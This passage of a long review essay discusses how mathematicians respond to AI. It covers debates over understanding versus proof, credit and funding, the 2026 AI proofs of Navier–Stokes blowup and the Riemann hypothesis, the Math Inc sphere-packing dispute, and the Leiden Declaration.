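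The notes are largely about understanding. This is hard to judge, so for centuries mathematicians have rewarded proofs instead, which worked because people rarely had one without the other. Williamson applies Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Mathematicians had already grudgingly accepted some computer proofs that nobody understands, such as a 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples, without drawing the lesson. More powerful systems will produce many more such proofs. Mathematicians must therefore change what they reward, and explain to the public and policymakers what they value.

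He gives an example of the kind of work that would then deserve credit. He and his collaborators wanted to find cubes of the highest possible dimension inside a graph built from permutations. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to write and improve short programs, found an excellent program overnight, but nobody knew why it worked. The mathematicians spent several days turning it into a construction that a person could follow, and found that the cubes' dimension grows like $n \log n$, which is within a constant factor of the best possible.

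Williamson starts from the difficulty a hiring committee has in measuring understanding, but he doesn't say how to measure it. He also discusses the safety risks of AI and suggests that mathematicians could help reduce them.

### What would count as important

Ochigame credits Venkatesh with a simple account of how mathematicians value open problems. In this account, they value a problem more if it is difficult, meaning many people have tried and failed to solve it, and more if it is central, meaning it is linked to many other questions they already consider important.

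Alephzero, the self-taught machine in Venkatesh's thought experiment, would disrupt this system. Suppose it solves in an afternoon a problem that has defeated everyone for fifty years. Those fifty years would then seem to reflect human limits, and people's failure to solve a problem would become a poor reason to admire it. A problem valued for its links to other problems would also become less important if they did. The machine could go on proving theorems, but mathematicians would have to work out again which ones they wanted. Venkatesh kept the discussion on people. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, recounts that Venkatesh set aside the question of whether the machine could enter realms beyond human comprehension, comparing this to a tree falling in an unpopulated forest.

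Venkatesh (2025), in *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines*, extends the argument from problems to concepts. He starts with the fact that two descriptions can be logically equivalent without being equally useful to a person. A group is a basic structure in algebra, in which you can multiply and take inverses. The mathematician William McCune used a theorem-proving program to show that you can define one with a single equation:

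$$x\cdot\bigl(y\cdot(((z\cdot z^{-1})\cdot(u\cdot y)^{-1})\cdot x)\bigr)^{-1}=u.$$

Venkatesh could never use this in his course. (He admits that he doesn't really know the ordinary axioms either, and reconstructs them from examples when he has to teach them.)

Venkatesh's next example is a problem that DeepMind's AlphaProof solved: find all positive integers $a$ and $b$ for which the greatest common divisor of $a^n+b$ and $b^n+a$ is the same for every large enough $n$. The only answer is $a=b=1$. As a number theorist, Venkatesh habitually chooses a prime $p$ and looks only at remainders on division by $p$. After some algebra, he found that the primes dividing $ab+1$ cause trouble, and he used this to finish the argument. AlphaProof worked directly with remainders on division by $ab+1$ itself, which usually isn't prime.

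If $m=ab+1$, then $ab$ leaves the same remainder as $-1$ on division by $m$. By a theorem of Euler's, there is an exponent $k$ for which $a^k$ and $b^k$ both leave remainder 1. If $n$ is one less than a multiple of $k$, then $a^n$ is an inverse of $a$ modulo $m$, as is $-b$, so $m$ divides $a^n+b$. In the same way, $m$ divides $b^n+a$. Since the greatest common divisor is eventually constant, $m$ must divide both numbers for every large $n$. When $n$ is a large multiple of $k$, $a^n+b$ leaves the same remainder as $1+b$, so $ab+1$ divides $b+1$, which forces $a=1$. The same argument with $a$ and $b$ swapped gives $b=1$.

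People prefer primes because remainders modulo a prime $p$ allow division and other operations familiar from school, so a mathematician can reuse old intuitions and has less to remember. Venkatesh suggests that arithmetic modulo a prime stands out in mathematics partly because it suits the human mind. AlphaProof has different limits on time and memory, so there is no particular reason to expect it to favor primes.

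On this view, concepts help people grasp arguments that would otherwise be too long to keep in mind. Machines can also help by taking over the routine parts, which reduces the need for concepts. Venkatesh once developed an elaborate theory, in the appendix to a paper, to find out whether a single sign was plus or minus. He likes the theory, but says that he and his co-author wouldn't have bothered if a machine could have given them the sign. If mathematicians use machines instead of developing such theories often enough, the language of mathematics might change so much that a mathematician of today and one of the near future could barely understand each other.

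This is speculation, as Venkatesh acknowledges, but he gives a historical example to show that it could happen. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a high-school teacher, solved a famous problem of Gauss's using some functions from a nineteenth-century textbook. Mathematicians disregarded the proof until after his death. He was an outsider and the textbook contained imprecisions, but Venkatesh suspects that the proof was also disregarded because explicit calculation of this kind had gone out of fashion. The example supports the claim that a change of language can hide good mathematics, but it is weaker evidence that machines will cause such a change. Heather Macbeth, a mathematician whom Avigad cites, has observed that formalizing encourages people to identify and name abstractions that the literature leaves implicit.

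Venkatesh ends the essay by discussing society. He adopts Philip Davis and Reuben Hersh's definition of mathematics as the study of mental objects with reproducible properties. For example, my idea of a right angle is the same as yours, and if you forget it, you're unlikely to remember a slightly wrong one. Communication is then part of mathematics, and mathematicians who can explain themselves only to each other are neglecting that part. He grants that autonomy let mathematicians study very deep structures, but thinks it came at a "very high cost", because they forgot the rest of human thought and lost the ability to explain why their work matters. This criticism is striking because he was one of the editors who had called that autonomy a precious heritage.

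Harris's charge hardly applies to Venkatesh, who writes about values and understanding, wants mathematicians to renegotiate their role with society, and thanks Harris for "tirelessly advocating" more contact with the humanities. However, when Venkatesh looks beyond mathematics, he looks mostly to historians and philosophers. In his essay he mentions DeepMind as the maker of AlphaProof but doesn't discuss what the company gains from solving olympiad problems.

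### Money, credit and admission

Ochigame denies that the needs of academic mathematicians are the main driver of automation. The US military, especially the National Security Agency, paid for much of the early work on formal verification because it wanted secure computers. Companies have vaguer aims. Microsoft, then the main developer of Lean, gave the software away, but its default interface ran inside Microsoft's own code editor, which connects users to the company's other products. Companies also use mathematics to show off their AI and attract investment.

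Ochigame then asks who will get the credit. Most of it now goes to whoever first completes a proof. If journals demand a formal version, the credit might go to whoever supplies it, or stay with whoever wrote the original paper, who would have to wait for someone else to make the result acceptable. Large projects also need programmers and people to clean data, who could be left out, as engineers were in physics. In 1988 the planners of a particle detector at Stanford drew up rules that made physicists authors of all the "physics papers" and excluded engineers from most of them. And if computing power becomes an advantage in finding proofs, rich institutions will get more of the credit. Ochigame would therefore give less credit to whoever finishes first and more to the gradual, collective work behind every major result.

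Harris says this debate is missing, though he helped edit the collection that published it. His complaint was about mathematicians, however, and Ochigame is an anthropologist.

Cheng, a mathematician, raises the wider debate unprompted. She wants people to consider technology's human, environmental, economic and political implications, and she proposes a universal basic income for those whose work machines take over. Her main concern is who gets to do mathematics. When a machine makes a skill redundant, people who lacked the skill can join in. Search engines, for example, have made her poor memory for definitions and references matter much less. She argues that journals serve mostly to hand out prestige, since mathematicians now read each other's papers online before publication, and that peer review could continue without journals.

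Her evidence is mixed. She once tried online software for submitting questions after talks, hoping that quieter people would use it. It encouraged competitive people to ask even more obnoxious questions, so she now walks around the room and talks to people.

Cheng tells a version of Harris's story about the typists. She agrees that mathematicians now do more unpaid work, and she objects to publishers who take it for free and sell it back to universities. But she remembers that the typists were usually women, sometimes the mathematicians' wives, and thinks the change was perhaps an improvement. If machines eventually do research and teach better than she can, she expects to retire and become a pianist, "with great joy". This is an attractive plan for someone with a basic income, but mathematicians can't provide one. Still, she has clearly thought about what she values, and she is much more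 cheerful about it than Harris.

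## Where they disagree, and what has happened since

By the end of 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, so mathematicians could argue about its proofs instead of thought experiments.

### Is a proof worth much if few people understand it?

Harris thinks mathematics is for understanding, so to him a proof that nobody understands is raw material at best. Others think a correct proof answers the question no matter where it came from. In *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI's Role in Research and Teaching* (Tang and Zhao, 2026), Ahsan Khan, a research associate at Harvard, said that the equations of general relativity would be the same "whether it was Einstein or Hilbert or ChatGPT" who supplied them.

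The AI proofs of 2026 vary a lot in how much people can get out of them. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For an incompressible fluid with velocity $u$, pressure $p$ and viscosity $\nu$, pushed by an outside force $f$, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

Nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions could reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that it can, if a suitable smooth force acts on it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the problem, allows such a force in its official statement of the problem, although many mathematicians care more about the case without one. According to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set about 10,000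 AI agents to work on 28 August, and they found the proof in less than 88 hours.

Specialists have a decent chance of understanding this proof, because the agents built on a strategy that two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already developed. But Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that OpenAI had not made the model available to the public. Five days before the announcement, Terence Tao had worried that a company could run an enormous search in private, solve a problem, and add almost nothing to mathematics. His example was Navier–Stokes. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarizes his series of posts.

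In October OpenAI released 722 papers that its models had generated, in nearly every subfield. Tsingos (2026) recounts in *Math Is Still Worth Studying in the Age of AI* how the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin lamented that the release had solved every problem he was working on. The release also included a proof of Barnette's conjecture, that if a polyhedron has three edges at every corner and an even number of sides on every face, you can walk along its edges, visit each corner exactly once and return to the start. Willison (2026) reposted a comment by Jake Boggan, who had thought about the conjecture on and off for 24 years. Boggan had really enjoyed the thousands of hours he spent on it, and the news made him sad "in a far-off way".

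People can learn a lot from a problem they never solve. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He started with cubes and looked at the differences between them:

$$1,\ 8,\ 27,\ 64,\ 125 \;\to\; 7,\ 19,\ 37,\ 61 \;\to\; 12,\ 18,\ 24 \;\to\; 6,\ 6.$$

The young Gowers noticed that if you start with the $n$th powers and keep taking differences, you eventually get $n!$ over and over (for cubes, $3! = 6$). This didn't help him prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he later understood polynomials much better for having found it himself. The story illustrates the value of struggling with a problem, but it is less convincing as an argument against letting machines solve problems, since Euler had proved the case of cubes over 200 years earlier and Gowers didn't know. A professional who needs new results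 to get a job can't ignore existing proofs so easily, though.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge and Claude proved in November, is the hardest case. It concerns the zeta function, which is $\sum 1/n^s$ when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1 and extends to other complex numbers. The zeros that matter all have real parts between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis puts every one of those real parts at exactly 1/2. AI had already proved that they are at most 3/8 away from 1/2, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. One consequence of the full hypothesis is that the number of primes up to $x$, written $\pi(x)$, satisfies

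$$\left|\pi(x) - \int_2^x \frac{dt}{\log t}\right| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

for some constant $C$ and every $x\ge 2$.

Mathematicians can be confident that the proof is correct. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the checks also confirmed that the code states the right hypothesis and doesn't exploit a loophole in the software. But Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

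In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026), Weatherall and Wolfson argue that generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. They discuss the philosopher Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that tells people whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought such an oracle would be a disaster, because mathematicians invent most of their concepts and methods while looking for proofs. A reader who can't follow a 17-million-line proof learns little more from it than they would from Rav's oracle.

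This goes too far. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then", and a proof of the hypothesis removes that condition from all of them. That is a contribution even if nobody reads the code, though a smaller one than it sounds, because most number theorists already believe the hypothesis and hope to learn why it is true.

Gowers didn't sign the letter in which 25 Fields medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. He thinks that many mathematicians, himself included, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do that. He doesn't want to tell them their temperament is wrong.

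A journal that shared the medallists' view could ask one author of each paper to explain it on video. That would be a fairly weak test, because a model can write the script. But an editor who enforced the rule strictly would have to reject a proof like the one of the Riemann hypothesis unless somebody learned to explain it.

Part of this dispute is about what people want, which no experiment will settle. The rest depends on what mathematicians learn from the long proofs. If somebody finds a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Alpöge's code that fits into a graduate course, or takes an idea from it to prove something else, correct proofs that nobody understands will look like a useful first step. If people are still citing the code in ten years but have learned nothing from it, Weatherall and Wolfson will have a much better case.

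### Can mathematicians choose?

Avigad wants mathematicians to adapt to AI and take charge of how they use it, while Harris objects to people who talk about AI as if no one could control it. Five organizers of a September 2025 workshop in Leiden tried to address both concerns. Three of them, Johan Commelin, Rodrigo Ochigame and Akshay Venkatesh, had also written for the *Bulletin* collection.

In March 2026, in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues urged mathematicians to engage with the technology, but insisted that its future "need not be something that happens to us". They warned that "means reshape ends", so that if machines are good at certain problems, people will start to treat those problems as the important ones. They proposed remedies including AI tests designed by mathematicians and open-source software with community oversight. They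 also suggested teaching students to pose problems and criticize arguments, in case machines take over the routine work.

The workshop participants disagreed about what they wanted to protect. Some looked forward to automating the tedious parts of writing proofs, while others suspected those parts contained something essential to the craft. Commelin and colleagues therefore advise caution with simple generalizations about what mathematicians value, which is good advice for both Harris and the Fields medallists.

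The bigger problem with the plan is that it is too slow. In March the organizers didn't know whether or when AI would surpass people at clearly defined tasks such as generating formal proofs. Their proposals depend on professional societies and wide consultation, which take years, but the Riemann hypothesis was settled eight months later. In September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society asked its president to declare an AI "emergency". According to Luckhurst's *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (2026), they wrote that in three months the leading models had gone from roughly the level of a strong student to solving open questions at the forefront of research. The society held a meeting on 29 October, with about 300 people in the room and 700 online.

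The Fields medallists released their letter on 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. They complained of a "severe misalignment" between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematics. Tao's signature is the most surprising, since he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao now thinks the companies are racing to build powerful, autonomous AI systems "regardless of their actual value to society". OpenAI released its 722 papers within a month of the letter.

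The Harvard mathematicians whom Tang and Zhao interviewed are making different choices about AI. Lorenzo Riva has avoided it in his research, largely because he worries that models might plagiarize his work. Tomer Schlank uses it to search the literature and to code, but has "serious concerns" about the ethics of solving problems with it. Several introductory courses banned technology from classes this autumn. At a summit in September, 24 mathematicians recommended more in-person written and oral assessment, and also training students to use AI in research.

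These choices are easier for a professor with a permanent job than for a student. In the summer of 2026 Buzzard wrote that any PhD student who was not paying $200 a month for the best models was crazy. If he's right, a student who would rather work without AI can do so, but will compete for jobs against people who use it.

Mathematicians can still decide what to teach and publish and whom to hire, but they have shown little power over what AI companies do. If a company clearly held back a result or dropped a project because mathematicians asked it to, that would be strong evidence for Harris's side. An independent advisory group formed in September, whose members include Gowers and the Harvard professor Melanie Matchett Wood, might provide such a case. It advises AI companies on how to release mathematical research. That influence is worth having, but it doesn't extend to whether machines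 produce the research.

### Math Inc and the sphere-packing project

A smaller dispute from early 2026 shows in more detail how a company can change a project that mathematicians thought was theirs. It concerns the densest way to pack equal balls. Maryna Viazovska proved that in eight-dimensional space no arrangement is denser than the one that puts the balls' centres on a pattern of points known as the $E_8$ lattice. The balls then fill $\pi^4/384$ of the space, or about 25%.

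Avigad is close to the project he describes, since one of its leaders, Sidharth Hariharan, is a PhD student at his university. Hariharan met Viazovska in early 2024, while he was an exchange student, and started a project to formalize her proof in Lean. The team wrote a detailed plan that broke the proof into pieces. In July 2025 they opened the project to the public, and volunteers joined. AI companies looking for test problems also approached the team, which was happy to accept code from AI systems and revised that code to meet its standards.

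The start-up Math Inc contributed in November and then went quiet. A few weeks before Avigad published his essay in March, Hariharan learned that the company had secretly used its AI agent, Gauss, to finish the whole proof. Gauss went on to formalize the corresponding result in 24 dimensions without further input from the team.

The team now had a formal proof but had lost some of what the volunteers wanted from the project, which was to understand the argument better and build a library that other people could use. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, and Avigad considers the formalization on its own "close to worthless". AI-generated proofs tend to be long-winded and good for only one purpose, and once a company has announced that a project is finished, people get little credit for tidying it up.

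Prominent members of the Lean community came to the team's defence. Math Inc then cooperated on crediting the team in its announcements and promised to help improve the code. In March Avigad called the community "cautiously optimistic". He was less diplomatic at a meeting of DARPA, the US military's research agency, where he told Math Inc's Jesse Han that the company's behaviour "wasn't good for anybody". Han said the hostile reaction had "hardened my resolve" to formalize all of mathematics.

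Harris has been harsher. He called the episode an "act of piracy", and when a workshop invited Han to speak in July, he compared this to the FBI inviting Al Capone to discuss the future of policing. The comparison is unfair because Capone broke the law, and Avigad doesn't accuse Math Inc of breaking any rule. The project team had published its plan and welcomed help from machines. They assumed anyone who joined would work with them, but had no way to enforce this.

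This makes the case more worrying for mathematicians' autonomy, because the same thing can happen to any open project. In September Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Buzzard had been leading a project to do the same. Protest didn't get the sphere-packing team their project back, but it did get them credit and a promise of help, so companies evidently care about their reputation among mathematicians.

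### The Leiden Declaration

The most organized attempt to protect that autonomy is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which came out of the same workshop as the March report. Harris was one of 16 participants who started drafting it at the end of the week, and they released it on 2 June. It is a joint statement rather than Harris's own. Ochigame, another of the 16, told Gizmodo that the group debated every point and published only after reaching full consensus, a process that "tested everyone's patience".

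The drafters list five values and a threat to each:

| What they value | What they think threatens it |
|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and explain why a result is true | AI produces plausible arguments that may be wrong, and overloads the people who review them |
| Results have authors who take credit and responsibility | Models reuse people's work without citing it, and developers have trained some of them in breach of copyright |
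| Anyone can in principle check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment | Jobs and funding may favour people with access to companies' technology |
| Mathematicians evaluate work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper |
| Mathematicians direct their own research and build up expert understanding | Questions that suit machines may displace the ones that experts think matter |

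Under the recommendations, individuals should disclose which tools they used and take responsibility for any errors. They should also consider whether a smaller or non-proprietary system would do, and whether protecting these values might be worth waiting longer for a result. Professional organizations should insist on peer review and support laboratories that are independent of industry. Governments should regulate AI companies and pay for public computing. Companies should meet the standards that mathematicians expect of each other and let employees speak openly about corporate policy.

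The drafters also explain why AI companies are interested in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof without human help, so a company can generate vast numbers of problems and train a model on whether it solves them. The companies hope this skill will carry over to general reasoning. Mathematicians who contribute to formal libraries may therefore be helping to build systems for purposes they would find abhorrent, such as mass surveillance.

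The events of the autumn fit the recommendations badly. The European Mathematical Society pointed out in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that the paper lists OpenAI as its author, whereas the drafters want specific people to take responsibility. The Riemann proof fits the recommendations in that independent mathematicians could check it within a day, faster than almost any traditional proof, but Alpöge released it without the human account of the main argument that the drafters suggest organizations might require.

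Harris reported that the Declaration gained more than 2,100 signatures within nine days, and by July it had over 3,000. Tao and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, although the union's secretary general did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. Peter Scholze called it "a wonderful declaration" in an IMA press release titled *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*. He avoids using AI when he thinks about mathematics, just as he wouldn't want it to educate his children.

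Gowers attended the workshop but didn't sign the Leiden Declaration, although he wrote in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that this wasn't mainly because of any concrete disagreement. Bachman's *The Leiden Declaration* describes the text as essentially an affirmation of norms mathematicians have long held. That is true of much of it, but the passages on warfare, surveillance and the environment go well beyond those norms.

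Those passages are also the closest match to Harris's 2024 essay. He complains in its abstract that mathematicians ignore the wider debate about technology, and thousands of them have now signed a document that addresses it. The essay may not have been what persuaded them, since sixteen people wrote the document after long consultation, and AI's progress between 2024 and 2026 gave mathematicians plenty of other reasons to worry.

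Signing is also free. Both the drafters and Commelin and colleagues recommend building AI for mathematics that no company controls, but that is very expensive. If governments pay for it and the resulting systems are good enough that researchers choose them over Claude or ChatGPT, mathematicians will have an alternative when they dislike what a company is doing. Otherwise, they will depend on the companies' goodwill and on public embarrassment, which worked up to a point on Math Inc.
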